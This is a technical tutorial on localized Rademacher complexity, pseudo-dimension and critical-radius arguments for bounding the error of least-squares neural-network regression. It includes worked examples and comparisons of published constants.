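# Localized Rademacher complexity and pseudo-dimension bounds for neural-network regression

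## What the regression problem is and what a convergence rate says

Nonparametric regression is the problem of estimating an unknown function from noisy examples without assuming a formula for it in advance. One way to do this is to fit a neural network by least squares. The fitted network will differ from the unknown function, partly because the number of examples is finite and partly because a network of the chosen size may not be able to reproduce the function exactly. This difference can be bounded with high probability using two measures of how flexible a family of functions is. Localized Rademacher complexity measures how well functions in the family that are close to the target can match pure noise. Pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points at which functions in the family can go above or below chosen thresholds in every possible pattern. The resulting bound gives a rate of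 convergence, which is a formula for how fast the error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

### The data, the target and the error

The data consist of n pairs (X, Y), each an independent draw from the same distribution. X is a list of d input variables, such as a customer's age, income and past purchases, and Y is an outcome, such as what the customer spends next. The target function f* gives the average outcome at each input:

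f*(x) = E[Y | X = x].

It is also the function with the smallest expected squared loss. To see this, take any other function f and expand the square. The cross term vanishes, because Y − f*(X) averages to zero at every input, and what remains is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − f*(X))²] + E[(f(X) − f*(X))²].

The first term on the right is noise, which no choice of f can reduce. The second is the squared L2 error of f, and it equals the excess risk, meaning the expected loss of f minus the expected loss of the target. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the loss, which halves the excess risk and changes nothing else.)

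Squared L2 error averages over the distribution of inputs, so it can be small even when an estimate is far off in a small region. An estimate that is off by 1 on a region containing 1% of the inputs and exact elsewhere has squared error 0.01, the same as an estimate that is off by 0.1 everywhere.

Farrell, Liang and Misra (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Estimation and Inference*, work in this setting and assume that inputs lie in the cube [−1, 1]^d and that the outcomes and the target both lie between −M and M for some constant M. Bounded outcomes are the only one of their assumptions that a practitioner might question. The assumption always holds for yes-or-no outcomes, but it rules out Gaussian noise, for instance.

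### One small network and its 25 parameters

A feedforward network passes the inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant (the "bias" in machine-learning usage), and applies an activation function to the sum. For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, that function is max(z, 0), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU with weights 1 and −2 and constant 0.5 turns the input (0.4, 0.1) into 0.7 and the input (0.1, 0.8) into 0, because the second sum is −1. The output unit returns its sum without applying an activation function.

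Picture two inputs on the left, then a column of three units, then a second column of three units, then one output on the right, with every unit connected to every unit in the next column and to nothing else. Practitioners call this fully connected design a multilayer perceptron. The depth L, the number of hidden layers, is 2. The width H is 3, and the number of hidden units U is 6. Each unit in the first column has two weights and a constant, which makes 9 parameters for the column. Each unit in the second has three weights and a constant, for another 12, and the output adds 4. The total W is 25. For any multilayer perceptron of constant width,

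W = (d + 1)H + (L − 1)(H² + H) + H + 1.

When a network has more than one hidden layer and a large width, the middle term dominates, so W grows roughly like LH². A network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 21,401 parameters.

Notation and parameter counts differ between papers. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, write W for the width and L for the number of linear maps between layers, so the same small network has W = 3 and L = 3. Kohler (2024), in *Statistical Theory for Deep Learning*, leaves out the constant at the output, which would give the network 24 parameters.

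A network architecture with varying parameters defines a class of functions. The empirical risk minimizer is the member of that class with the smallest average loss on the sample. To keep the fitted function bounded, Farrell and colleagues restrict the search to networks whose output stays between −2M and 2M, where M is a fixed constant that is not tuned. They place no limit on the individual weights.

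### Where the error comes from

Approximation error is the distance ε from the target to the closest network in the class, and it enters the squared error as ε². A network with six ReLU units computes a surface made of a few flat pieces, so it cannot follow a finely curved target however much data there is. Statistical error arises because the average loss on n observations only approximates the expected loss, so the network that looks best on the sample may not be the best in the class. Optimization error is the amount by which the trained network's average loss exceeds the smallest average loss in the class.

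A short argument shows that the three add up. Let f̂ be the trained network and g any other network in the class, and let the "gap" be the largest difference, over all networks in the class, between expected loss and average loss on the sample. The expected loss of f̂ exceeds its average loss by at most the gap. Its average loss exceeds that of g by at most the optimization error. The average loss of g exceeds the expected loss of g by at most the gap again. Therefore

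excess risk of f̂ ≤ excess risk of g + 2 × gap + optimization error,

and choosing g as the best network in the class turns its excess risk into the approximation error. Jiao and colleagues call this the symmetric decomposition.

Enlarging the network lowers the approximation error but widens the gap, so network size has to depend on n. The optimization error depends on the training algorithm. Because the average loss is not convex in the weights, gradient descent may stall without being near the minimum. Classical analyses set this error to zero by assuming that training finds the empirical risk minimizer. The derivation below uses the same assumption until it reaches training.

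### Rademacher complexity, worked for two functions

Bounding the gap requires a measure of how well the class can fit chance patterns in the sample. Rademacher complexity measures this by replacing the outcomes with random signs σ₁, …, σ_n, each +1 or −1 with probability ½, independent of each other and of the data. For a function f, the average (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(Xᵢ) is large when the values of f line up with the signs. The (global) Rademacher complexity is the expectation, over both signs and data, of the largest such average over the class.

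A symmetrization inequality connects Rademacher complexity to the gap. *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) recounts that the expected largest deviation between sample averages and true means over a class is at most twice the class's Rademacher complexity. Applying this inequality to the networks' losses bounds the gap.

A class containing a single function has complexity zero, since the signs average out and there is nothing to choose. Now take two functions, one equal to +1 everywhere and the other to −1 everywhere. Whichever sign has the majority, one of the two functions sides with it, so the largest average is |σ₁ + … + σ_n|/n. With n = 4 there are 16 equally likely sign patterns:

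- 2 patterns have all signs alike and give 1;
- 8 patterns split three to one and give ½;
- 6 patterns split evenly and give 0.

The complexity is (2 × 1 + 8 × ½ + 6 × 0)/16 = 0.375. At n = 100 the same calculation gives about 0.080, and for large n the value approaches 0.80/√n. At the other extreme, a class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1 at any n, and the inequality then gives no useful bound. (Koltchinskii takes absolute values before maximizing and others do not. For this pair the two conventions agree; for a single function they do not.)

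The example also shows the weakness of the global measure. Two functions a fixed distance apart already have complexity of order n^(−1/2), and adding more functions never lowers it. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, conclude that error bounds built on global Rademacher averages are never of smaller order than 1/√n. This is worse than necessary in some problems, because the fitting procedure will most likely pick a function with small error and so use only a small part of the class. If the two constant functions differ by h instead of 2, their complexity is about 0.40h/√n. Localization uses the fact that this complexity shrinks in proportion to the distance between the functions.

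### Reading "with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ)"

Bounds in this field typically guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ), the squared L2 error is at most A + Cγ/n, where A collects the approximation and statistical terms, C is a constant, and the user picks γ. The probability is over the draw of the n training pairs. The bound does not show whether a particular sample is one of the exceptions. If a thousand teams each collected their own sample of size n and fitted their own network, we would expect at most about 50 of them to have errors above the bound with γ = 3, since e^(−3) is 0.0498, and at most one with γ = 7.

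Greater confidence loosens the bound only slightly. At n = 10,000, moving from γ = 3 to γ = 7 adds 0.0004C. A bound on the average error over samples gives a much weaker guarantee for individual samples. If we know only that the average is at most B, Markov's inequality shows only that no more than one sample in a thousand has error above 1,000B. Converting a high-probability bound into a bound on the average loses little. If the high-probability bound holds for every γ, integrating the failure probability shows that the average error is at most A + C/n. Farrell and colleagues note that their high-probability bounds imply, under somewhat different conditions, expected-risk bounds similar to those the statistician Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved earlier for deep ReLU networks.

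A statement about the limit is even weaker, because an error that tends to zero as n grows can still be any size at the sample size one has. The bounds of Farrell and colleagues hold at finite n, once n exceeds both the pseudo-dimension of the network class and (2eM)², which is about 30 when M = 1.

### What a rate means, and Stone's yardstick

A convergence rate determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error by a given factor. If the error behaves like n^(−a), where n is the number of observations, halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many observations. That is four times the data at a rate of n^(−1/2) and twice the data at 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times the data at the slower rate and ten times at the faster. Because a rate leaves out the constant factor, it describes how one estimator's error changes with sample size but does not rank two estimators at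 the same n.

What counts as a good rate depends on how smooth the target is. The smoothness β is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. Farrell and colleagues, for example, require every partial derivative up to order β to be at most 1 in absolute value. For targets of smoothness β in d variables, Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, showed under regularity conditions that the optimal rate for the unsquared L2 error is n^(−β/(2β+d)). Squaring gives the yardstick for everything that follows:

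n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This is a minimax rate, so no estimator can guarantee a faster one over the whole class of such targets. An estimator may still do better on a particular target. For example, ordinary linear regression attains the rate 1/n if f* is a straight line.

A rough calculation with a simpler estimator shows where the exponent comes from. This estimator divides the input cube into K^d small cubes and fits a separate polynomial in each. Kohler's notes show that such piecewise polynomials can come within order K^(−β) of a β-smooth target, so the squared approximation error is of order K^(−2β). If the inputs are evenly spread, each small cube contains about n/K^d observations, so the statistical error is of order K^d/n. The two errors are of the same order when K = n^(1/(2β+d)), and substituting this K gives Stone's rate.

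| Inputs d | Smoothness β | Exponent 2β/(2β+d) | Data needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4/5 | 2.4 times as much |
| 10 | 5 | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 10 | 2 | 2/7 | 11 times |
| 20 | 2 | 1/6 | 64 times |
| 100 | 2 | 1/26 | 67 million times |

The last row shows the curse of dimensionality, which affects networks as much as any other method when smoothness is the only assumption about the target. The second row marks the boundary β = d/2, above which Stone's rate is faster than n^(−1/2). No argument based on global Rademacher complexity can establish a rate that fast.

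### How the method developed

Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Rademacher Processes and Bounding the Risk of Function Learning*, found a way past that barrier for noiseless data, where the outcomes equal the target exactly and the class contains it. They began with a crude bound on the error, discarded every function farther from the target than the bound allowed, computed the complexity of what was left, and repeated. About five rounds suffice for a tolerance of one in a million. Handling noisy data required studying the differences between each function and the target, whose variance shrinks with the function's excess risk. Bartlett and colleagues credit this idea to Pascal Massart. In 2005 they combined the two approaches into bounds computable from the data, and in 2006 Koltchinskii extended the analysis to empirical risk minimization in general. All these methods involve solving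 for a critical radius, the distance from the target at which further shrinking no longer improves the bound. Farrell, Liang and Misra then applied the method to deep ReLU networks, in a 2018 preprint and in *Econometrica* in January 2021. They used pseudo-dimension to control the local complexity, which let them leave the weights unbounded. Their bound matches Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors for one purpose-built architecture, but the rate they could prove for the ordinary multilayer perceptron is slower.

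## Turning the fitted network's error into a random fluctuation

The symmetric decomposition compares each network's average loss on the sample with its expected loss. This is wasteful because much of the difference between the two is common to all networks. If a sample contains unusually noisy outcomes, every network's average loss goes up, but their ranking barely changes. Subtracting the target's loss from the network's loss at each observation removes most of this shared noise.

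Write ℓ(f, Z) for the loss of a function f at an observation Z = (X, Y), and define the excess loss

g_f(Z) = ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(f*, Z).

Let E stand for the expectation over a new observation, with the fitted network held fixed, and E_n for the average over the sample. Then E[g_f] is the excess risk of f, which is never negative. The sample version E_n[g_f] can be negative, since a flexible network may fit the sample better than the target does.

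### When the class contains the target

Start with the excess risk of the empirical risk minimizer f̂, and add and subtract its sample version:

E[g_f̂] = (E − E_n)[g_f̂] + E_n[g_f̂].

The last term is the average loss of f̂ minus the average loss of f*. If f* belongs to the class, f̂ competed against it and did at least as well, so this term is at most zero. Dropping it leaves the basic inequality:

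E[g_f̂] ≤ (E − E_n)[g_f̂].

The inequality holds for every sample. Its left side is the error we want to bound, and its right side is the difference between an expectation and a sample average, so we can bound the error by bounding this random fluctuation.

For squared loss the fluctuation has a concrete form. Write Y = f*(X) + ξ, where the noise ξ averages to zero at every input. Expanding the square gives g_f = (f − f*)² − 2ξ(f − f*), and the fact that E_n[g_f̂] ≤ 0 becomes

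E_n[(f̂ − f*)²] ≤ 2 E_n[ξ(f̂ − f*)].

The fitted network can therefore be far from the target at the sampled inputs only if its errors correlate with the noise ξ. Rademacher complexity measures how strongly functions in a class can correlate with random signs, which take the place of ξ.

### When no network equals the target

A curved target lies outside any class of ReLU networks of fixed size. The target may then have a smaller average loss than f̂, and the step that dropped E_n[g_f̂] fails. Farrell and colleagues repair it with a network that does belong to the class. Let f_n be the network closest to the target, where distance means the largest difference at any input, and let ε be that distance. Because f̂ minimizes the average loss over the class, E_n[g_f̂] ≤ E_n[g_{f_n}], and therefore

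E[g_f̂] ≤ (E − E_n)[g_f̂] + E_n[g_{f_n}].

The first term is the same fluctuation as before. The second is much easier to bound because it is the average excess loss of a single network that does not depend on the data. Both terms still measure loss relative to f*, which matters later in the discussion of convexity.

### Two conditions on the loss

Bounding either term requires a link between differences in loss and differences in prediction. Farrell and colleagues assume two such links, with constants C, c₁ and c₂:

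- The loss is Lipschitz in the prediction: |ℓ(f, Z) − ℓ(g, Z)| ≤ C|f(X) − g(X)|.
- The excess risk grows quadratically around the target: c₁E[(f − f*)²] ≤ E[g_f] ≤ c₂E[(f − f*)²].

For squared loss the excess risk equals the squared L2 error, so c₁ = c₂ = 1. The Lipschitz condition follows from the factorization

(Y − f)² − (Y − g)² = (g − f)(2Y − f − g).

When outcomes lie between −M and M and predictions lie between −2M and 2M, the last factor is at most 6M in absolute value, so C = 6M. The outcomes must be bounded for this step, because otherwise no single constant works for every Y.

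Logistic loss applies when Y is 0 or 1 and the network estimates the log-odds of Y = 1. The loss is −Yf + log(1 + e^f). Its slope in f is the predicted probability minus Y, which lies between −1 and 1, so C = 1. Quadratic growth follows from expanding the expected loss around f*. The first-order term vanishes because the predicted probability at f* equals the true probability. The second derivative is 1/(e^f + e^(−f) + 2), which is at most ¼, so c₂ = 1/8. This derivative is smallest at the most extreme log-odds, ±2M, which gives c₁ = 1/(2(e^(2M) + e^(−2M) + 2)).

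These constants differ from the published ones. The September 2019 version of the paper by Farrell and colleagues puts ½ in front of the squared loss and lists C = M. But their estimator allows predictions up to 2M, so C should be 3M. For example, if the outcome is −M and two predictions are near 2M, the halved losses differ by about 3M times the difference between the predictions. Their logistic c₁ also has M where it should have 2M. These corrections change the constants in the final bound but not its rate.

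The lower constant c₁ can be very small for logistic loss. If M = 3, the true probabilities may range from about 5% to 95% and c₁ is about 0.0012, so an excess risk of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared error in the log-odds is below about 0.81. In *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove quadratic growth for a reweighted logistic loss, and they too have to assume bounded predictions and probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1. Farrell and colleagues also verify both conditions for Poisson, gamma and multinomial logistic regression, again with bounded predictions.

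### The best network's term

Bernstein's inequality bounds how far the average of n independent copies of a bounded variable rises above its mean. If the variance is σ² and no value is more than D from the mean, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ) the difference is at most

σ√(2γ/n) + 2Dγ/(3n).

Apply this to g_{f_n}. By quadratic growth its mean is at most c₂ε², and by the Lipschitz condition its variance is at most C²ε². Farrell and colleagues arrive at

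E_n[g_{f_n}] ≤ c₂ε² + Cε√(2γ/n) + 7CMγ/n.

The middle term is ε times a factor of order n^(−1/2), so the inequality ab ≤ ½a² + ½b² bounds it by ½ε² + C²γ/n. The whole expression is therefore of order ε² + γ/n, and the best network's sampling noise adds no term of order n^(−1/2).

### The Bernstein condition

The same calculation works for every function in the class. The variance of a variable is at most its mean square, so the Lipschitz condition and then quadratic growth give

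Var(g_f) ≤ E[g_f²] ≤ C²E[(f − f*)²] ≤ (C²/c₁)E[g_f].

The variance of the excess loss is at most a constant B = C²/c₁ times the excess risk, which is known as the Bernstein condition. As a network gets closer to the target, its excess loss varies less, so the sample average estimates its excess risk more precisely.

| Loss | M | C | c₁ | B = C²/c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 6 | 1 | 36 |
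| Squared | 3 | 18 | 1 | 324 |
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 0.052 | 19 |
| Logistic | 3 | 1 | 0.0012 | 811 |

The constant for squared loss is smaller if predictions satisfy the same bound as outcomes. Jiao and colleagues clip the network's output to that bound and obtain a constant of 16 times the square of the bound.

### Why a supremum over the whole class is slow

The fluctuation (E − E_n)[g_f̂] is random both because the sample average E_n is random and because the network f̂ was trained on the same sample. The crudest way to handle the dependence of f̂ on the sample is to bound the fluctuation at f̂ by the largest fluctuation over the class.

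A coin-flipping example shows how much this gives away. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, ignore the inputs, and let the class contain every constant c between −1 and 1. The target is 0 and the least-squares fit is the sample mean Ȳ. For a constant c, the excess loss is c² − 2cY, and its fluctuation is 2cȲ. The largest fluctuation in the class is 2|Ȳ|, which the constants +1 and −1 attain between them. At the fitted constant c = Ȳ, the fluctuation is only 2Ȳ². The averages over samples are:

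| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual excess risk, Ȳ² | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Fluctuation at the fitted constant, 2Ȳ² | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Largest fluctuation in the class, 2\|Ȳ\| | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The basic inequality is off by a factor of two at both sample sizes. The supremum is off by a factor of 16 at n = 100 and 160 at n = 10,000, because the functions farthest from the target produce it, and least squares almost never selects those functions.

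The supremum is of order at least n^(−1/2) in any class that contains a function at a fixed distance from the target, as is the Rademacher complexity of two constant functions. In *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, van der Laan (2026) notes that the supremum is also at most of this order for classes small enough to obey a uniform central limit theorem. This gives an excess risk of order n^(−1/2) and, typically, an unsquared L2 error of order only n^(−1/4).

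For networks whose size grows with n, using a global supremum worsens the exponent in the error rate. Jiao and colleagues obtain a squared error of order n^(−2β/(4β+d)) this way, up to logarithms, whereas Stone's rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For ten inputs and smoothness β = 5, the exponent shrinks in size from 1/2 to 1/3, so halving the squared error takes eight times the data instead of four.

### A fixed function and the rate 1/n

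Suppose, as a thought experiment from van der Laan, that some function chosen before seeing the data happened to satisfy the basic inequality. Call its excess risk r. Because the function is fixed, the fluctuation is an ordinary sample average with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ² is the variance of its excess loss. Ignoring constants,

r ≤ σ/√n.

Treating σ as a constant gives r of order n^(−1/2), the slow rate again. But the Bernstein condition gives σ² ≤ Br, so

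r ≤ √(Br/n), and hence r ≤ B/n.

The improvement comes from substituting each bound on r back into the inequality to get a smaller one. For B = 1 and n = 10,000, starting from r ≤ 1, the inequality gives r ≤ 0.01. The standard deviation is then at most 0.1, so the next bound is 0.001. The next two rounds give about 0.0003 and 0.0002, and the bounds converge to 1/n = 0.0001.

Bernstein's inequality turns this into a statement with a probability attached. With probability at least 1 − e^(−γ),

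r ≤ √(2Brγ/n) + 2Dγ/(3n).

The square root is at most r/2 + Bγ/n. Moving r/2 to the left side and doubling gives r ≤ (2B + 4D/3)γ/n.

The variance shrinks faster when the risk curves more sharply around the target, and not every loss curves quadratically. Babii and colleagues consider losses for which the excess risk is at least a constant times the L2 distance to the target raised to the power 2κ, with κ ≥ 1. The variance is then at most a constant times r^(1/κ), and repeating the algebra gives r of order n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). This rate is 1/n for quadratic growth (κ = 1) and slows towards n^(−1/2) as κ increases. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use for classification, κ = 1 + 1/α, where a larger α means that fewer cases lie near the boundary between the two decisions. With α = 1 the rate is n^(−2/3).

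The fitted network depends on the sample, so a bound for one fixed function does not apply to it. We need a bound that holds for all networks at once and is smaller for networks closer to the target. This bound replaces 1/√n with a larger quantity δ that reflects the complexity of the class, and the same algebra then gives an excess risk of order δ² instead of 1/n.

### Why comparing with the best network requires convexity

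It might seem more natural to compare f̂ with the best network in the class than with a target no network can reach. Let f₀ be the network with the smallest expected loss. The basic inequality holds with f₀ in place of f*, and it has no approximation term. The trouble is the Bernstein condition. For squared loss, van der Laan shows that the excess risk of f over f₀ equals

E[(f − f₀)²] − 2E[(f − f₀)(f* − f₀)].

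Fast rates follow if the cross term E[(f − f₀)(f* − f₀)] is never positive. This holds when the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If the cross term were positive, moving a little way from f₀ towards f would give a function closer to f*. That function would also be in the class, by convexity, so f₀ could not be the member closest to f*.

Network classes are not convex. For example, a network with one input and a single hidden ReLU unit computes a function that either never decreases or never increases. Such networks can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), but not their average, |x|/2, which falls and then rises.

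In the same class, the Bernstein condition fails around the best network. Let the target be |x|, with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and noisy outcomes. The best constant has squared error 1/12, while the network 0.4 + 0.4 max(x, 0) has 1/15, so the best network is not a constant and must slope one way. Its mirror image slopes the other way and, by symmetry, has the same expected loss. The excess risk of one over the other is therefore zero, but their losses differ on individual observations, so the difference has positive variance. The Bernstein condition fails because it requires this variance to be at most a constant times the excess risk.

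The resulting slow rate can be real and not just a weakness of the proof. In the earlier example, the class contains only the constants +1 and −1. If Y is ±1 with mean 1/√n, the constant +1 is better by 4/√n in expected squared loss. But for large n, the sample mean is negative about 16% of the time, and least squares then picks −1, so the average excess risk over the best member is about 0.63/√n. Lee, Bartlett and Williamson drew attention to this role of convexity in 1998.

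### Comparing with the target, and what it costs

Using f* instead of f₀ as the reference function avoids the problem, because the cross term is then zero and quadratic growth holds for every f, whatever the shape of the class. In the |x| example, each of the two best networks has positive excess risk over f*, and the Bernstein condition bounds the variance of its excess loss.

Babii and colleagues use a different method to the same end, keeping the best member of the class as the reference point but measuring distances through the unrestricted minimizer. Let Δ be the excess risk of the best member over that minimizer. By the triangle inequality, a function whose risk exceeds the best member's by at most s lies within √((s + Δ)/c₁) + √(Δ/c₁) of the best member. The variance of the loss difference is then at most of order s + 2Δ instead of s. This weaker form of the Bernstein condition holds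 without convexity, and the extra term is harmless if Δ is no larger than the error bound one hopes to prove. Their final bound contains 2Δ.

A factor above one on the approximation error appears with either approach. To see where it comes from, pick any λ > 0 and split the excess risk of f̂ as

E[g_f̂] = (1 + λ)E_n[g_f̂] + {(1 + λ)(E − E_n)[g_f̂] − λE[g_f̂]}.

The first term is at most 1 + λ times the sample excess loss of the best network, and the average of this bound over samples is 1 + λ times the approximation error. The negative term in the braces offsets the fluctuation. If the fluctuation is at most √(Br)δ, where r = E[g_f̂], then the expression in braces is at most (1 + λ)√(Br)δ − λr, which is at most (1 + λ)²Bδ²/(4λ) whatever the value of r.

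Setting λ = 1 gives twice the approximation error plus Bδ². This is the asymmetric decomposition that Jiao and colleagues use for fast rates. Setting λ = 0.1 lowers the factor on the approximation error from 2 to 1.1 but triples the statistical term. At λ = 0 the offset disappears, and the bound returns to the slow rate. The high-probability bound of Farrell and colleagues has a factor of at least 4 on ε² for least squares.

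The factor does not affect the rate when the network grows with n, because the approximation error then shrinks too, but it does matter for a network of fixed size. If the best such network has squared error 0.01, the fast bound with λ = 1 levels off at 0.02 as n grows. The symmetric decomposition has a factor of exactly one, so its bound approaches 0.01 at the slower rate n^(−1/2), and with enough data it is the tighter of the two.

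## Localizing the complexity and solving for the critical radius

The fast rate derived above assumes that the fluctuation (E − E_n)[g_f̂] is at most √(Br)δ, where r is the excess risk of f̂ and B is the Bernstein constant. To prove the rate, we need to define δ and show that the bound holds for every network simultaneously. Both steps start from the Rademacher complexity of the functions near the target.

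### Local complexity and the critical radius

Let G be a class of differences from the target, such as f − f* for every network f, and measure the size of a difference h by ‖h‖ = √E[h²]. The localized Rademacher complexity at radius δ is

R(δ) = E sup { (1/n) Σ σᵢh(Xᵢ) : h in G, ‖h‖ ≤ δ }.

The critical radius δ_n is the smallest δ > 0 for which R(δ) ≤ δ².

The two sides of this inequality are noise and signal. A function at distance δ from the target has an expected squared loss δ² higher than the target's, and this excess is the signal that lets least squares distinguish the two. The noise is R(δ), which measures how well functions within that distance can match random signs. Beyond the critical radius the signal exceeds the noise, but within it a wrong function can have a lower loss on the sample than the target by chance.

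For the simplest case, let G consist of the constant functions t with t between 0 and 1. Among the functions with t at most δ, the largest sign-weighted average is δ times the mean of the random signs when that mean is positive, and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is about 0.40δ/√n. Setting this equal to δ² gives δ_n = 0.40/√n and δ_n² = 0.16/n, which is the 1/n rate found earlier for a single fixed function.

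### The star hull and the unique crossing point

The critical radius can understate the error of least squares when the class has gaps. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise, +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that the target is zero. Let the class contain the zero function and 1,000 others, each equal to +0.1 or −0.1 at every input in a pattern unrelated to the others. Every nonzero function is at distance 0.1 from the target, so R(δ) is zero for δ < 0.1 and the critical radius is zero. But with n = 100, the largest sample average of the noise times the function's value, over the 1,000 functions, is about 0.032 on average. The function that attains it has a sample loss about 2 × 0.032 − 0.01 = 0.054 lower than the target's, so least squares picks it and has squared error 0.01.

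The remedy is to fill the gaps. The star hull of G contains every function in G and every shrunken copy of it:

star(G) = { th : h in G, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 }.

In the example, the local complexity of the hull is about 0.32δ up to δ = 0.1 and stays at 0.032 beyond that. It equals δ² at δ = 0.18, so δ_n² = 0.032, which is above the actual error of 0.01. Only the analysis uses the hull, and the fitted function still comes from the original class. The hull is also not much larger than the class. Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, cite a lemma showing that taking the hull adds at most log(2/ε) to the logarithm of the covering number, apart from a factor of two in the scale ε.

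For a star hull, R(δ)/δ never increases with δ. To prove this, take δ₁ < δ₂ and let t = δ₁/δ₂. If h is in the hull and ‖h‖ ≤ δ₂, then th is also in the hull and ‖th‖ ≤ δ₁. Shrinking h by the factor t shrinks its average against the signs by the same factor. Hence R(δ₁) ≥ tR(δ₂), and dividing by δ₁ gives

R(δ₁)/δ₁ ≥ R(δ₂)/δ₂.

For δ > 0, the condition R(δ) ≤ δ² is the same as R(δ)/δ ≤ δ. As δ grows, the left side never increases, while the right side increases from zero without limit. R has no jumps, because R(δ) never decreases and R(δ)/δ never increases. So unless every function in G is zero, the equation R(δ) = δ² has exactly one positive solution, δ_n, and the inequality holds at every larger δ.

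We rarely know R exactly, but we can solve the inequality with an upper bound on R instead. The solution is at least δ_n, so we can use it in place of δ_n. Since R(δ)/δ is non-increasing, we also have R(δ) ≤ δδ_n for every δ ≥ δ_n.

### Radius or squared radius

Some papers solve for the critical radius δ_n, and others solve for its square, r* = δ_n². Bartlett and colleagues localize by r = δ², so they define ψ(r) = R(√r) and solve ψ(r*) = r* for the fixed point r*. They call a function ψ sub-root if it is nonnegative, never decreases, and has a ratio ψ(r)/√r that never increases. The star-hull argument proves that ψ is sub-root here. A fixed point of 0.01 in one paper and a critical radius of 0.1 in another may describe the same bound, because the error bound contains r* to the first power but δ_n squared.

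Another difference is that Bartlett and colleagues include the Bernstein constant B in ψ. For a class with R(δ) = δ√(p/n), this changes the fixed point from p/n to B²p/n. Their error bound divides the fixed point by B, which leaves a term of order Bp/n.

The equation is easy to solve numerically by the same repeated substitution used for a fixed function. Bartlett and colleagues show that after each round, the ratio of the current value to r* is at most the square root of its previous value, so nine rounds starting from 100r* give a value within 1% of r*.

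### A concentration inequality that uses the variance

R(δ) is an average over samples, whereas a high-probability bound has to cover nearly every individual sample. Michel Talagrand proved the inequality that closes this gap, and Olivier Bousquet sharpened its constants. Take a class of functions whose values lie in an interval of length D and whose variances are at most σ², and let S be the largest value of (E − E_n)[g] over the class. With probability at least 1 − e^(−γ),

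S ≤ E[S] + √(2γ(σ² + 2D·E[S])/n) + Dγ/(3n).

Symmetrization bounds E[S] by twice the Rademacher complexity R of the class. Splitting the square root and applying 2√(uv) ≤ u + v then gives a simpler form:

S ≤ 4R + σ√(2γ/n) + 4Dγ/(3n).

The more elementary bounded-difference inequality uses only the fact that changing one observation changes S by at most D/n. It gives S ≤ E[S] + D√(γ/(2n)). The table compares what the two inequalities add to the complexity term when D = 1, n = 10,000 and γ = 3.

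| Largest standard deviation σ | Bounded differences | Talagrand–Bousquet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0122 | 0.0126 |
| 0.1 | 0.0122 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0122 | 0.0006 |

A variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5. At that value Talagrand–Bousquet is slightly worse, and its simpler form also doubles the complexity term. Bartlett and colleagues therefore remark that the inequality does not help for the full class. It helps only for functions near the target, whose excess losses have low variance. Without the variance term, every bound would include a confidence term of order n^(−1/2), however small the local complexity was.

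### The bound for every network at once

Let G be the class of excess losses g_f, and let δ_n be the critical radius of its star hull. Suppose the values of every g_f lie in an interval of length D ≥ 1 that contains zero, and let δ = max{δ_n, √(Dγ/n)}. *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (Lin and Syrgkanis, 2026) likewise states a guarantee for treatment policies in terms of a "confidence-adjusted critical radius".

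Shrink every g_f with ‖g_f‖ > δ until its norm equals δ, and leave the others alone. The resulting functions all belong to the star hull and have norm at most δ. Their Rademacher complexity is therefore at most R(δ) ≤ δ², and their standard deviations are at most δ. By the choice of δ, the Talagrand–Bousquet inequality bounds their largest fluctuation by

4δ² + √2δ² + (4/3)δ² < 7δ².

Undoing the shrinking multiplies the fluctuation of a distant function by ‖g_f‖/δ. So with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ), every network f in the class satisfies

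(E − E_n)[g_f] ≤ 7δ‖g_f‖ + 7δ².

Bartlett and colleagues use this rescaling for star-shaped classes, and van der Laan gives a version that divides each function by its norm. The bound holds for all networks simultaneously, so it holds for the fitted one.

### The self-bounding step

Suppose first that the class contains the target, and let r be the excess risk of f̂. The basic inequality bounds r by the fluctuation. The Lipschitz and quadratic-growth conditions give ‖g_f̂‖² ≤ Br, so

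r ≤ 7δ√(Br) + 7δ².

The unknown r appears on both sides, but only as a square root on the right. Young's inequality, ab ≤ ½a² + ½b², with a = √r and b = 7δ√B gives

7δ√(Br) ≤ ½r + (49/2)Bδ².

Subtracting ½r from both sides and doubling gives r ≤ (49B + 14)δ². Since δ² is at most δ_n² + Dγ/n, and the squared L2 error is at most r/c₁, we arrive at

squared error ≤ C(δ_n² + γ/n).

If the class does not contain the target, the average excess loss of the closest network adds a term of order ε² + γ/n. The bound becomes C(δ_n² + ε² + γ/n) and holds with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−γ).

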